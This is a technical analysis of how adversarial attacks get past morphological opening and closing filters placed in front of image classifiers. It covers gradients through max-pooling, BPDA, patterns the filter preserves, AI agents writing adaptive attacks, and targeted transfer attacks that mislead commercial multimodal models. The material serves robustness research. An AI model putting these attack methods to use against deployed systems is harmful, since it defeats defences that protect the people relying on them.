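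On FashionMNIST, the majority vote of 14 irreversible transformations was about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than that of the 14 reversible ones. Voting hides how the weaker transformations perform, and there is no clean-accuracy figure for opening or closing alone on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-100. In the feature-squeezing tests, where the networks had not been retrained, median filters lowered clean accuracy by up to eight points. An opening and closing of the same size could lower it more.

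Retraining also complicates the security test. Both the filter and the change of network can weaken an attack computed on the old network and applied to the new one. A fair experiment would compute the attack on the network trained on filtered images, first without the filter and then with it.

### Traffic signs and newer defences

There seem to be no published tests of an opening or a closing under adversarial attack on medical scans or traffic signs. For traffic signs, the nearest result is in *FAdeML* (2018), which reports tests of averaging filters in front of a VGG network on GTSRB, a German set of sign photographs, under attacks such as FGSM. Top-five accuracy, the share of images whose true sign was among the network's top five guesses, rose as the filter widened to 32 neighbouring pixels or a radius of about three pixels. It then fell as the filter began to blur away features that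 distinguish the signs. Opening and closing probably also have a best size, but it may differ from that of averaging filters.

Newer work tends to build filtering into the network or combine it with other methods. In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) replaced a network's first layer with one that has larger kernels, more convolution filters and max pooling. Max pooling takes the largest value in each small window, so it is a dilation that keeps only some of the output pixels. Their networks were more robust than earlier designs that did not use adversarial training, and competitive with adversarially trained ones. This setting is a harder test than most of ATHENA's because a white-box attack on such a network has to pass through the new layer. But the pooling acts on learned features rather than raw pixels, and the result does not separate its effect from that of the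 larger kernels.

In their study of bilateral filters, Stalder and colleagues describe geometrically what any filter of this kind can do. An ideal filter moves an image back towards the set of natural images, so it cancels perturbations that point away from that set and keeps much of those that run close to it. An opening instead moves images towards its fixed points, which are the images it leaves unchanged. These include many images that no camera would produce, such as a face covered in white 3×3 blocks, and exclude ordinary photographs with thin bright details. Training on opened images could make the network more accurate on the fixed points that come from real photographs, but it does not train the network on the ones an attacker would construct.

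## Attacks that compute gradients through the filter

An attacker can compute gradients through an opening, even though the opening deletes detail that nobody can recover from its output. The gradient exists at nearly every image and ordinary deep-learning software can compute it, so PGD can attack the filter and the classifier together. There seem to be no published attacks of this kind on an opening or a closing, so the account of how they work is a derivation, and the measured results come from related filters.

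### Losing information, lacking an inverse and lacking a gradient

A filter loses information if two different images can give the same output. It has an inverse only if every possible output image comes from exactly one input. It has a useful gradient if a small change to an input pixel usually changes the output by a small, predictable amount. These properties are easy to confuse, but they come in many combinations:

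| Operation | Loses information | Has an inverse | Has a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging black and white | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffling the 256 brightness levels | No | Yes | No |
| Enlarging an image by repeating pixels | No | No | Yes |
| Converting colour to grey | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rounding to eight brightness levels | Yes | No | No |
| Opening or closing | Yes | No | Yes |

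Enlarging an image has no inverse because most large images are not enlargements of a smaller one. When values are rounded, the output stays constant over many input levels and then jumps, so rounding has no useful gradient.

PGD needs only the gradient, and the attacker already has the original image, so there is no need to reconstruct it from the filtered one. Irreversibility therefore does not protect the transformations that Liao and colleagues left out of their adaptive attacks.

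### Two max-pooling layers

Max pooling, a standard layer in image classifiers, takes the largest value in each small window. Most networks move the window two pixels at a time, which shrinks the image. Moving it one pixel at a time (a stride of 1) gives one output per input pixel, and the result is a dilation.

A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed, as Mondal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) use in *Morphological Network* to write erosion as a negated maximum. If P is max pooling with a 3×3 window and a stride of 1, the four filters with a 3×3 square are:

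D(x) = P(x)

E(x) = −P(−x)

O(x) = P(−P(−x))

C(x) = −P(−P(x))

The formulas also hold at the image border if the pooling layer ignores positions outside the image, as Kornia's filters do by default. Putting an opening in front of a classifier is therefore equivalent to adding two pooling layers with no weights to learn.

Hermary, Tochon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Grayscale Mathematical Morphology with Smooth Morphological Layers* that max pooling is differentiable almost everywhere, and that researchers have trained layers of exact erosions and dilations by ordinary gradient descent for classification, denoising and edge detection. Before explaining this, they say that minima and maxima are not differentiable, which may be one source of the confusion. Attacks use the same backward pass as training, except that they change the pixels instead of the weights.

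Guo and colleagues expected median filtering to be a weak defence because an attacker can backpropagate through it. The same reasoning applies to opening and closing.

### Where the gradient goes

Every pixel of an opened image is a copy of some input pixel, and slight changes to other input pixels don't affect it. The gradient of an opened pixel is therefore 1 with respect to the input pixel it copies and 0 with respect to all others. When several opened pixels copy the same input pixel, their contributions to the gradient of the classifier's loss add up.

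The table shows a row of seven pixels and its opening by a three-pixel line, the structuring element, which ignores positions outside the row. The fourth line gives made-up values for the classifier's gradient at each pixel, which is how much the loss rises when that pixel of the opened row brightens by one level.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 50 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
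| Opened value | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Copied from pixel | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient at the opened pixel | +1 | +2 | −4 | +3 | +1 | −2 | +5 |
| Gradient at the original pixel | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

Four pixels in the opened image take their value from pixel 3, so the loss gradient for pixel 3 is 2 − 4 + 3 + 1 = +2. An attacker who ignored the opening would darken pixel 3, because the classifier's own gradient there is −4. An attacker who accounts for the opening should brighten it, because the positive gradients at the other three pixels outweigh the −4. Brightening pixels 1, 3 and 6 by one level each raises the loss by 6.

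Without ties, the pixels with zero gradient in an opening are exactly those it darkens, because they never set the minimum of a window. In a closing, they are the pixels it brightens. For an open-close filter, the software traces each output pixel back through the closing and then through the opening.

Ties are the exception. Suppose pixel 4 is also at 60. Raising pixel 3 alone changes nothing, because pixel 4 keeps the minimum at 60, but lowering pixel 3 by one level still lowers four opened pixels. The slope depends on the direction, so the opening has no gradient at this row. Some software assigns the whole +2 to one of the tied pixels, and some divides it between them. Dividing it works better for PGD, because the attack then raises both pixels, which raises the opened values.

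Exact ties are very common in 8-bit images, though they would almost never occur if pixel values were continuous. On a wall of uniform brightness, all the pixels in every window are tied. If PGD starts from a random point within the budget, the ties disappear at the first step.

### PGD on the filter and the classifier

To attack f(g(x)), where g is an opening and f the classifier, PGD starts from a random point, projects onto the budget and repeats as before, and the attacker keeps the image with the highest loss. Only the gradient step changes:

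1. Open the current image, and record which input pixel supplied each opened value.
2. Run the classifier on the opened image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that image.
3. For each input pixel, add up the gradients at all the opened pixels that copied it. If there are none, the total is zero.
4. Move each input pixel by α in the direction of its total's sign, and leave pixels with a total of zero where they are.

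In practice, an attacker would put the two pooling layers in front of the classifier and run an existing PGD program on the combined network. The software carries out the first three steps automatically. The two small pooling layers add very little to the running time of a deep network.

### Why the attack can look weaker than it is

Many pixels get no gradient. In the example, PGD leaves four of the seven pixels unchanged. After a random start, the pixel values in a flat area such as a wall are independent random numbers, and a pixel gets a gradient if it is the darkest in at least one of the windows that cover it. The chance of this is 50% for a three-pixel line, 44% for a 2×2 square and 24% for a 3×3 square, so an attack on a 3×3 opening begins by changing only about a quarter of the pixels in flat areas.

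The zeros are correct, since a small change to one of those pixels has no effect on the opened image. But a gradient describes changes to one pixel at a time, and brightening an opened area often requires changing many together. Suppose a 3×3 block stands alone on a dark background, with all nine pixels at level 100. The attacker wants to brighten the block and can change each pixel by up to eight levels, in steps of two. The opened block is only as bright as its darkest pixel. If the software assigns the gradient to one pixel at a time, PGD needs nine steps to raise all nine pixels to 102, and 36 steps to raise them to 108. After ten steps, which are enough for many attacks on unfiltered networks, the opened block is only two levels brighter. Darkening the block by eight levels takes only four steps on a single pixel.

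Which pixel the filter copies can also change during a step. In the row of seven, raising pixel 3 from 60 to 70 has the full effect that the gradient predicts. Above 70, pixel 5 becomes the darkest in its window, and the opened pixel 5 stays at 70 however far pixel 3 rises. FGSM with a budget of 16 levels would raise pixel 3 to 76 without accounting for this change. An attack that takes steps of two levels would account for it, because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

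More and smaller steps therefore help with both problems. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many an attack needed to converge. They also argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust if the attack succeeds just as often. Several random starts also help, because the opening copies different pixels for each start.

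### Soft minima and maxima

An attacker can also replace the minimum and maximum with smooth versions that spread the gradient over the whole window. Mondal and colleagues use such versions to train morphological networks, because an exact maximum updates only one element of the structuring element per training step. For a flat structuring element B, their formulas become:

soft D(x)(p) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · x(p − b))

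soft E(x)(p) = −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−β · x(p + b))

Both sums run over all offsets b in B. A larger β makes the soft versions follow the exact ones more closely. With nine pixels in the window, each soft version differs from the exact value by at most log(9)/β. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this limit equals 5.6 brightness levels at β = 100 and about half a level at β = 1,000.

In the soft erosion, pixels further above the minimum brightness get a smaller share of the gradient. With β = 100, a pixel eight levels above the minimum gets about 4% as much as the darkest pixel. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still moves that pixel by a full step. For the isolated block at level 100, the soft erosion gives all nine pixels a positive gradient, and PGD raises the block to 108 in four steps instead of 36.

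Hermary and colleagues use a different smooth maximum, a weighted average in which brighter pixels get exponentially larger weights:

S(x) = Σ xᵢ · exp(α · xᵢ) / Σ exp(α · xᵢ)

Here α controls the sharpness and is unrelated to the PGD step size. The output of this version stays within the range of the pixel values, which is convenient for training. It is less suitable for an attack, because brightening a pixel that is more than 1/α below the average lowers the result, so the gradient has the wrong sign for that pixel. With the logarithmic version, every pixel's share of the gradient is positive.

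The attacker should still run the exact filter in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using a substitute for the filter in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective, or failed completely, because the attack then optimises against the wrong system.

### The identity as a substitute

Using the exact filter forward and a smooth substitute backward is BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced for defences without usable gradients. They note that it can also give a more useful gradient for a network that is already differentiable, which is the situation with an opening. In its simplest form, the substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged:

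∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f, computed at the image g(x)

In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies that gradient to the unfiltered image. The attacker needs to be able to run the filter but doesn't need to know how it works. The method assumes that the filter g changes the image x only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. Because the gradient is approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack that uses the exact gradient.

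In the row of seven pixels, the condition fails badly. The opening lowers pixel 2 by 30 levels and pixel 4 by 20. With the identity as the substitute, PGD would darken pixels 3 and 6 and brighten the rest. A one-level step in these directions would lower the loss by 4, whereas a one-level step using the exact gradient would raise it by 6.

For a 2×2 or 3×3 square on a large photograph, g(x) is usually close to x, and the identity may work well as a substitute for g over much of the image. It works poorly when the structuring element is wide compared with the objects. If a 5×5 opening erases most of a handwritten digit, the classifier sees an almost black image, and its gradient there contains little information about the erased strokes. The average top-hat is a simple measure of how close g(x) is to x.

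The identity can fail as a backward substitute even where the filter hardly changes the image. The isolated 3×3 block passes through a 3×3 opening intact, so g(x) = x. Suppose the classifier's gradient is positive at eight of its pixels and slightly negative at the ninth. An attack using the identity darkens the ninth pixel, and the opening then darkens the whole block. A soft opening would work better here, because the attack would follow the sum of the nine gradients. An attacker can easily try the exact gradient, the soft one and the identity, and keep whichever perturbation works best on each image.

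### Adaptive tests of related filters

BPDA has already defeated input transformations without gradients. Guo and colleagues had tested theirs on ImageNet against attackers who did not know about the transformation. They tried JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, random crops and two more elaborate methods. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible, and quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches of clean photographs. In one test, they trained each network on transformed images and attacked the network alone, with perturbations whose L2 norm averaged 6% of the image's.

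| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under four filter-unaware attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 65.41% | 41–50% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.29% | 31–48% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 31–40% |

Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of the two elaborate methods to their being random and hard to differentiate through. Athalye and colleagues then attacked all five transformations on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used BPDA with the identity against JPEG and the reduction in brightness levels. For the random methods, they also averaged the gradient over many random draws. Against the strongest defence, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance for every image. The perturbation's norm was 1% of the image's, which for a typical photograph is a change of about one brightness level per pixel.

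BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images when Athalye and colleagues used it against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with a similar one from a generative model. However, Defense-GAN runs a long search for each image, and an opening is far simpler to approximate.

The closest test to an attack through an opening used a 3×3 average filter. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) fooled classifiers by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly. When they passed the finished images through the filter, three MNIST networks labelled 59%, 64% and 80% of them correctly, and two CIFAR-10 networks 45% and 50%. They then added the filter to each network as its first layer and attacked the combination, with a success rate of nearly 100%. The same design could test an opening, with two max-pooling layers in place of the average.

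Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in low-pass filters, which remove fine detail by frequency, in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. They optimised a single noise pattern to add to any image of a tissue sample, using PGD with a budget of 20/255 on one large pathology network. Training the pattern on 900 images took about 13 minutes. It reduced the network's accuracy at recognising tissue types in new images from 97.37% to 12.27%, and also worsened the performance of six other networks not used to optimise it. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

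A low-pass filter in front of the networks largely restored their accuracy. Wang and colleagues then optimised a second pattern with the filter included. With the filter in place, this pattern severely reduced the accuracy of the original network and substantially reduced that of the other six. An attacker may therefore need to know the filter but not the network behind it. The filter also blurred the images, and Wang and colleagues considered the loss of detail clinically unacceptable.

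By contrast, *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) reports that its defence held in several settings where the attacker knew about it. But the strongest version combines the filter with adversarial training, which provides robustness by itself, and a bilateral filter alone helped very little in Stalder and colleagues' tests. In *GraCIAS* (2020), which compares image operations under PGD with BPDA, a Gaussian filter kept 17.11% accuracy. This is low, but higher than JPEG's accuracy in the adaptive tests described earlier.

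The literature has no adaptive test of an opening or a closing, which is a little surprising because one would be easy to run. Thang and Matsui (2020) studied attacks aimed at image filters in *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, and Suresh and colleagues included max pooling in a network's first layer, but neither tested an opening on raw pixels. For a 3×3 opening in front of an ordinary ImageNet network, accuracy under a well-run attack at 8/255 would probably be close to zero, because an opening gives the attacker an exact gradient and accuracy fell that low even with JPEG, which has no useful gradient.

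### Signs that an attack has failed

If such a test did find high robust accuracy, the first explanation to consider would be a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. The longer attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
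- With an unlimited budget, the attack still fails on some images. Against an opening, an attacker with no limit can always substitute an already opened picture from another class, which the filter leaves unchanged.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The second sign appeared in thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack at 8/255, but only 67% under perturbations made for another network. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%, lower than that of adversarial training without the encoding.

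An adaptive attack on an input filter has also gone wrong if it fools fewer images than an attack that ignores the filter. This could easily happen with an opening if someone ran ten steps of PGD with exact minima and stopped there.

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weaker than the best possible one, so testers should run several attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each fool 60 of 100 images, and 40 of those images are the same, together they fool 80. Robust accuracy is then 20%, not the 40% measured with either attack alone.

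### Attacks written by AI agents

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well AI agents can write adaptive attacks, a task that used to require a specialist. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images within a set budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 from a course, with short code that is easy to read.

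The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model in the first version of the study, and the table shows how many of the 51 research defences it got through each stage.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

The agent could run some defences but not differentiate through them, almost always because a component had no obvious smooth version. In other cases, it obtained a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial images. In one attempt, it wrote a backward pass that returned the sum of the input pixels. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

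In the July 2025 version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report higher success rates. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research defences, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. AI models have improved greatly since then, so today's agents would probably do better.

An opening would be one of the easier defences for such an agent to break. It has no randomness and takes only a few lines of code, and the agent can make it differentiable by replacing a library call with two max-pooling layers. If the agent keeps the library call, it can still use BPDA with the identity. It would be harder for the agent to notice that a ten-step attack had stalled and needed more steps or a softer minimum in the erosion.

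## Attacks that use patterns the filter preserves or enlarges

An attacker who knows the structuring element can design a perturbation that gets through an opening or a closing without computing a gradient through the filter. The attacker can derive from the filters' definitions which patterns pass through unchanged and which small changes spread to many more pixels. Nobody seems to have published how often such patterns fool a classifier behind a morphological filter, so the success rates below come from tests of other filters.

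### Patterns built from 3×3 blocks

A 3×3 opening or closing leaves an image unchanged if the image is a grid of 3×3 blocks, each filled with any single value. The opening sets each pixel to the highest of the minima of the nine 3×3 squares that contain it. One of those squares is the pixel's own block, whose minimum is the pixel's own value, so the opening can't darken the pixel. An opening never brightens a pixel either, so the pixel keeps its value. The same argument works for a closing, with minima and maxima swapped.

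On a flat background, an attacker can draw any such pattern. A 224×224 image fits 74 whole blocks in each direction, with two rows and two columns left at the background level. Across three colour channels, the attacker can freely choose 74 × 74 × 3 = 16,428 values, compared with 150,528 values in the full image. With a budget of 8/255, each block can differ from the background by up to eight levels, and the filter leaves the whole pattern unchanged.

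Restricting the perturbation to blocks weakens the attack somewhat. For the earlier weighted-sum classifier with weights of random sign, a 3×3 opening of a flat greyscale image cut the gain from the best perturbation at 8/255 from 15.7 to about 0.5. An attacker who expects the opening adds up the nine weights in each block and shifts the whole block in the direction of the sum's sign. Weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so a block contributes about 2.5 times as much as a single pixel instead of nine times as much. The 5,476 blocks together raise the score by about 4.2, and the opening removes none of this gain. In a trained network, less would cancel if the gradients at neighbouring pixels tend to agree, and more if they tend to alternate.

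### Offsets over regions of a photograph

Few photographs are flat, and adding a block pattern to a textured image does not produce an image that the opening leaves unchanged. The attacker can instead add a constant amount across larger regions. Each output pixel of a 3×3 opening depends on a 5×5 neighbourhood of the input. If the attacker adds the same amount to all 25 pixels, the output pixel changes by that amount, however rough the texture is.

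If an attacker brightens a 16×16 region by eight levels, the opening preserves the full offset wherever a pixel's 5×5 neighbourhood lies inside the region, which is the inner 12×12 pixels. In the two-pixel border, the change is between zero and eight levels. Each output pixel of an open-close filter depends on a 9×9 neighbourhood, so only the inner 8×8 pixels are certain to change by the full eight levels. For a 32×32 region, this inner part is 24×24 pixels, or 56% of the region.

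An attacker can use any brightness curve that keeps the levels in order, not just a constant offset. An opening depends only on the ranking of the pixel values, so all such curves pass through it in the same way. Raising the contrast of a region and then opening it gives the same interior as opening it first and then raising the contrast. Clipping at black or white also keeps the levels in order, so this holds even when an offset pushes some pixels past 255.

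An attacker who uses regions of 16×16 pixels has only 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers to choose. Having so few helps a black-box attacker, who can change some of them, submit the image and keep the change if the answer gets worse for the defender. The answers already include the effect of any filter, as in ATHENA's query tests. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* reports that a search restricted to 1/64 of the original dimensions still found nearly optimal perturbations, and that 1,000 queries were enough to fool Google's Cloud Vision service. In a 224×224 colour image, 1/64 is 2,352 values, about a seventh of what the 3×3 blocks allow. However, the paper limited the frequencies of the perturbation and did not use blocks.

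### One changed pixel becomes nine

An opening can also enlarge a perturbation. In the earlier example, an isolated bright 3×3 block takes the value of its darkest pixel. If eight pixels are at 1.0 and one is at 0.5, raising the darkest pixel by 0.1 raises all nine output pixels from 0.5 to 0.6. The L2 norm of the change grows from 0.1 to √(9 × 0.1²) = 0.3.

A 3×3 opening can multiply the L2 norm of a perturbation by five. If a bright 5×5 square on black has one darker pixel at its centre, the opening gives all 25 pixels the centre's value, so changing the centre by 0.1 changes the output by 0.5 in the L2 norm. This is the worst case, because no input pixel can determine the value of more than 25 output pixels.

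If a classifier is correct on every image within an L2 distance r of the opened image, the classifier with the filter is therefore guaranteed to be correct only within r/5 of the original. An averaging filter never enlarges an L2 change away from the image border. Neither filter enlarges a change in the L∞ norm.

### Two black pixels that break a stroke

An attacker can make an opening delete real detail by adding a few dark specks. The next table shows this for a white stroke three pixels high and ten pixels long on a black background, where 1 is white and 0 is black. The attacker blacks out two pixels in the middle row, three columns apart.

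| Stage | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stroke | 1111111111 | 1111111111 | 1111111111 |
| After the attack | 1111111111 | 1110110111 | 1111111111 |
| After a 3×3 opening | 1110000111 | 1110000111 | 1110000111 |
| After a closing as well | 1110000111 | 1110000111 | 1110000111 |

The stroke is exactly as high as the 3×3 square, so the square fits only where three adjacent columns are completely white. Columns 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 qualify. Columns 4 and 7 each contain a black pixel, and the two columns between them are too narrow to hold the square. The opening therefore leaves all four columns black, a gap of 12 pixels that includes the two the attacker changed. The closing cannot repair the gap, because a black 3×3 square now fits inside it.

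The attack depends on the spacing between black pixels. A single black pixel makes the opening delete only one column, which the closing then fills. Two black pixels four columns apart leave a 3×3 white block between them, and the closing again fills both gaps. If they are three columns apart, no 3×3 block fits between them, so the opening also deletes the columns in between, and the attacker can repeat the pattern along the stroke. Six black pixels can make the opening erase a stroke 20 columns long, although a person would still see the stroke, with six small holes in it.

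*A Cosmic Watershed* (2007), a paper on finding empty regions in maps of galaxies, lists cutting through narrow isthmuses among the ordinary effects of an opening. An attacker therefore only has to narrow a stroke in places for the opening to cut it there. Without the filter, the classifier would receive a nearly intact stroke, so in this case the filter makes the system easier to attack.

Three other filters would prevent this particular attack. A 3×3 median fills both black pixels, since each has eight white neighbours. A close-open filter also restores the stroke because it applies the closing first, but the same attack with black and white exchanged defeats it. Opening by reconstruction followed by a closing would restore the stroke too, but it has the weakness described earlier.

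The attack needs an L0 budget because it turns white pixels black. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker could darken the two pixels by only eight levels, and the filter would then darken 12 pixels by eight levels. Real MNIST strokes also have soft grey edges and curves, so an attacker would have to find the best pixels for each digit. The attacker could do this by trial and error with a copy of the filter.

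### Smooth perturbations and SmoothFool

Offsets over whole regions are useful to an attacker only if slowly varying perturbations can fool classifiers. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *SmoothFool*, built an attack that produces perturbations of any chosen smoothness:

1. Use DeepFool to find a nearby image that the classifier mislabels.
2. Compute the direction w that points straight across the decision boundary there.
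3. Blur w with a Gaussian filter of width σ pixels.
4. Scale the blurred direction until it would reach the boundary, treating the boundary as flat.
5. Add the result to the image, and repeat until the label changes.

Ordinary clipping would create sharp edges in the perturbation wherever a pixel's value would fall below black or rise above white. The attack avoids this by blurring the correction over neighbouring pixels.

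The next table gives the widest blur at which the attack still fooled the more resistant of two networks on all images, and the widest at which it still did so on 20% of them.

| Dataset | σ for 100% success | σ for 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.1 pixels | 7.8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 pixels | 124.4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 19.3 pixels | 165.3 pixels |

A 3×3 opening or closing computes each output pixel from a 5×5 neighbourhood. A perturbation blurred over 19 pixels changes little within that area, so the filter should leave most of it intact. Digit classifiers were harder to fool with smooth perturbations, probably because a digit's label depends on thin strokes.

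On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on half of the images at a σ of about 33 pixels, roughly the width of the picture. Dabouei and colleagues describe this as adding a carefully chosen constant to each colour channel. A truly constant tint passes through any sequence of openings and closings unchanged, for the same reason as the regional offsets. The filtered image would still differ from the one tested, so the classifier might label it differently.

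They also tested several defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, none of which used a morphological filter, on perturbations computed without knowledge of the defence. With HGD, a learned denoiser, smooth perturbations with σ = 5 fooled the classifier on 66.2% of images, compared with 11.2% for DeepFool. With an adversarially trained network, the figures were 72.8% and 12.3%. But the smooth perturbations were much larger than DeepFool's, which may explain part of the difference.

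### Transfer attacks in 2026

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on networks the attacker has, called surrogates, and uses it against a network the attacker cannot inspect. Several recent transfer attacks favour low-frequency perturbations, partly because fine patterns tend to work only on the surrogate.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encoded each ImageNet picture with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and altered the compressed code instead of changing the pixels directly. Small changes to this code decode into mostly smooth changes to the picture. They optimised each code for 150 steps, averaging the loss over random resizing and cropping, and smoothed the change to the code every ten steps.

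With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time against the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure, compared with 35.5% for the best of seven other attacks. Against NRP, another learned purifier, the figures were 77.3% and 57.7%. Both purifiers are far more elaborate than an opening, and the attack used no knowledge of them. The results therefore suggest that smooth perturbations are hard to remove in general, though they do not show that an opening would do worse than a purifier.

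Other recent results are better for the defender. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial models that describe images in words. They weakened the high frequencies of the gradient at each step and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if a model's description of the altered picture matched a different picture chosen in advance. The table shows success rates on 100 pairs of pictures. The unfiltered figures come from a separate experiment with the same settings.

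| Filter | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 29% | 3% | 22% |

The blur is very mild, since about 62% of each output value comes from the original pixel, yet it stopped most of the attacks. An attack that favours low frequencies can evidently still depend on fine detail. One likely reason is that the attack takes the sign of the filtered gradient, so every pixel moves by a full step and sharp edges reappear wherever the sign changes. The attack also did not account for the blur. An attacker who did could restrict the perturbation itself to smooth patterns, instead of smoothing only the gradient.

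Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested their attack against a 3×3 median filter, the closest relative of an opening and closing. The filter lowered the attack's mean success rate across six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 85.5% to 60.5%. JPEG compression lowered it to 80.3%, using fewer brightness levels to 77.8%, and DISCO, a learned purifier, to 58.7%. The median filter also lowered the success rate of an older attack, MPCAttack, from 69.0% to 38.2%.

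Jia and colleagues optimised their attack over random changes of brightness and colour balance. They did not include filters among these changes or design the attack to be low-frequency, yet most of the perturbations survived the median filter. A 3×3 opening and closing might do about as well as the median filter here, or better in flat areas of the picture, but this test is not enough to tell.

### Moving edges instead of changing brightness

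Attackers can also bend the image by giving each pixel a small displacement, as Xiao and colleagues did. If an object shifts by one pixel, the opened object shifts by one pixel too, so the filter exactly preserves a displacement that is the same whole number of pixels throughout a neighbourhood. Fractional displacements blur neighbouring pixels together, so the filter preserves them only approximately.

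Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, tested purifiers against such attacks, computing white-box versions for each defence. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images, with displacements of up to three pixels before smoothing. DiffPure's accuracy was 79.10% under ordinary perturbations at 8/255, but only 23.06% under displacement. For LM, a purifier that changes images to make them more likely under a diffusion model, accuracy fell from 70.12% to 13.09%. On traffic signs, with displacements of up to 1.2 pixels, DiffPure's accuracy was 21.88%.

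Nan and colleagues' purifier estimates the displacement and the clean image together. It reached 48.24% on CIFAR-10, but the type of attack must be specified in advance. An opening cannot estimate a displacement. It would also leave in place much of a coarse 7×7 patch, another attack they tested.

### Are coarse perturbations larger or easier to see?

Although coarse patterns survive the filter, a defender can argue that filtering still makes attacks harder. If attackers can't use fine patterns, they may need a larger perturbation, which could exceed the allowed size or become visible.

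The weighted-sum classifier supports this argument. With random signs, the largest possible gain is roughly inversely proportional to block width, falling from 15.7 for single pixels to 4.2 for 3×3 blocks and about 0.8 for 16×16 blocks. Trained networks do not have random weights, so experiments are needed to measure how much using blocks weakens an attack on them.

SmoothFool provides some of the evidence. The next table gives its average L2 norms as typical changes per value, in brightness levels out of 255, for perturbations with a modest blur of σ = 2. The ImageNet row assumes 224×224-pixel images.

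| Dataset | DeepFool | SmoothFool, σ = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 levels | 16–21 levels | 1.5–1.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9–1.0 levels | 7.4 levels | 7.6–8.4 times |
| ImageNet | 0.16–0.18 levels | 0.36–0.38 levels | 2.0–2.3 times |

Dabouei and colleagues report that requiring smoothness made perturbations 1.8 times as large on all datasets, but their figures for the small images in CIFAR-10 show a far greater increase. On photographs, smoothness roughly doubled the perturbation, which still averaged less than half a brightness level. A blur of σ = 2 is too narrow for the perturbation to pass through a 3×3 opening unchanged, and wider blurs require larger perturbations. But the smooth perturbations on photographs could grow about twentyfold before their typical change reached eight brightness levels.

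The 2026 attack by Shaar and colleagues also needed large changes. Its nominal limit was 16/255, but it penalised larger changes instead of forbidding them. The reported average image quality (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels) corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, which would be impossible if every change stayed within the limit. The comparison with attacks that keep strictly to 16/255 is therefore uneven, and the larger changes may explain part of the attack's success against purifiers.

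The success of targeted attacks on commercial models depends heavily on perturbation size. Yuan and colleagues found average success rates of 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. If a filter forced attackers to double the perturbation for the same effect, those limited to 16/255 might succeed about half as often. Making a classifier give any wrong label is easier, so the filter could reduce the success of untargeted attacks much less.

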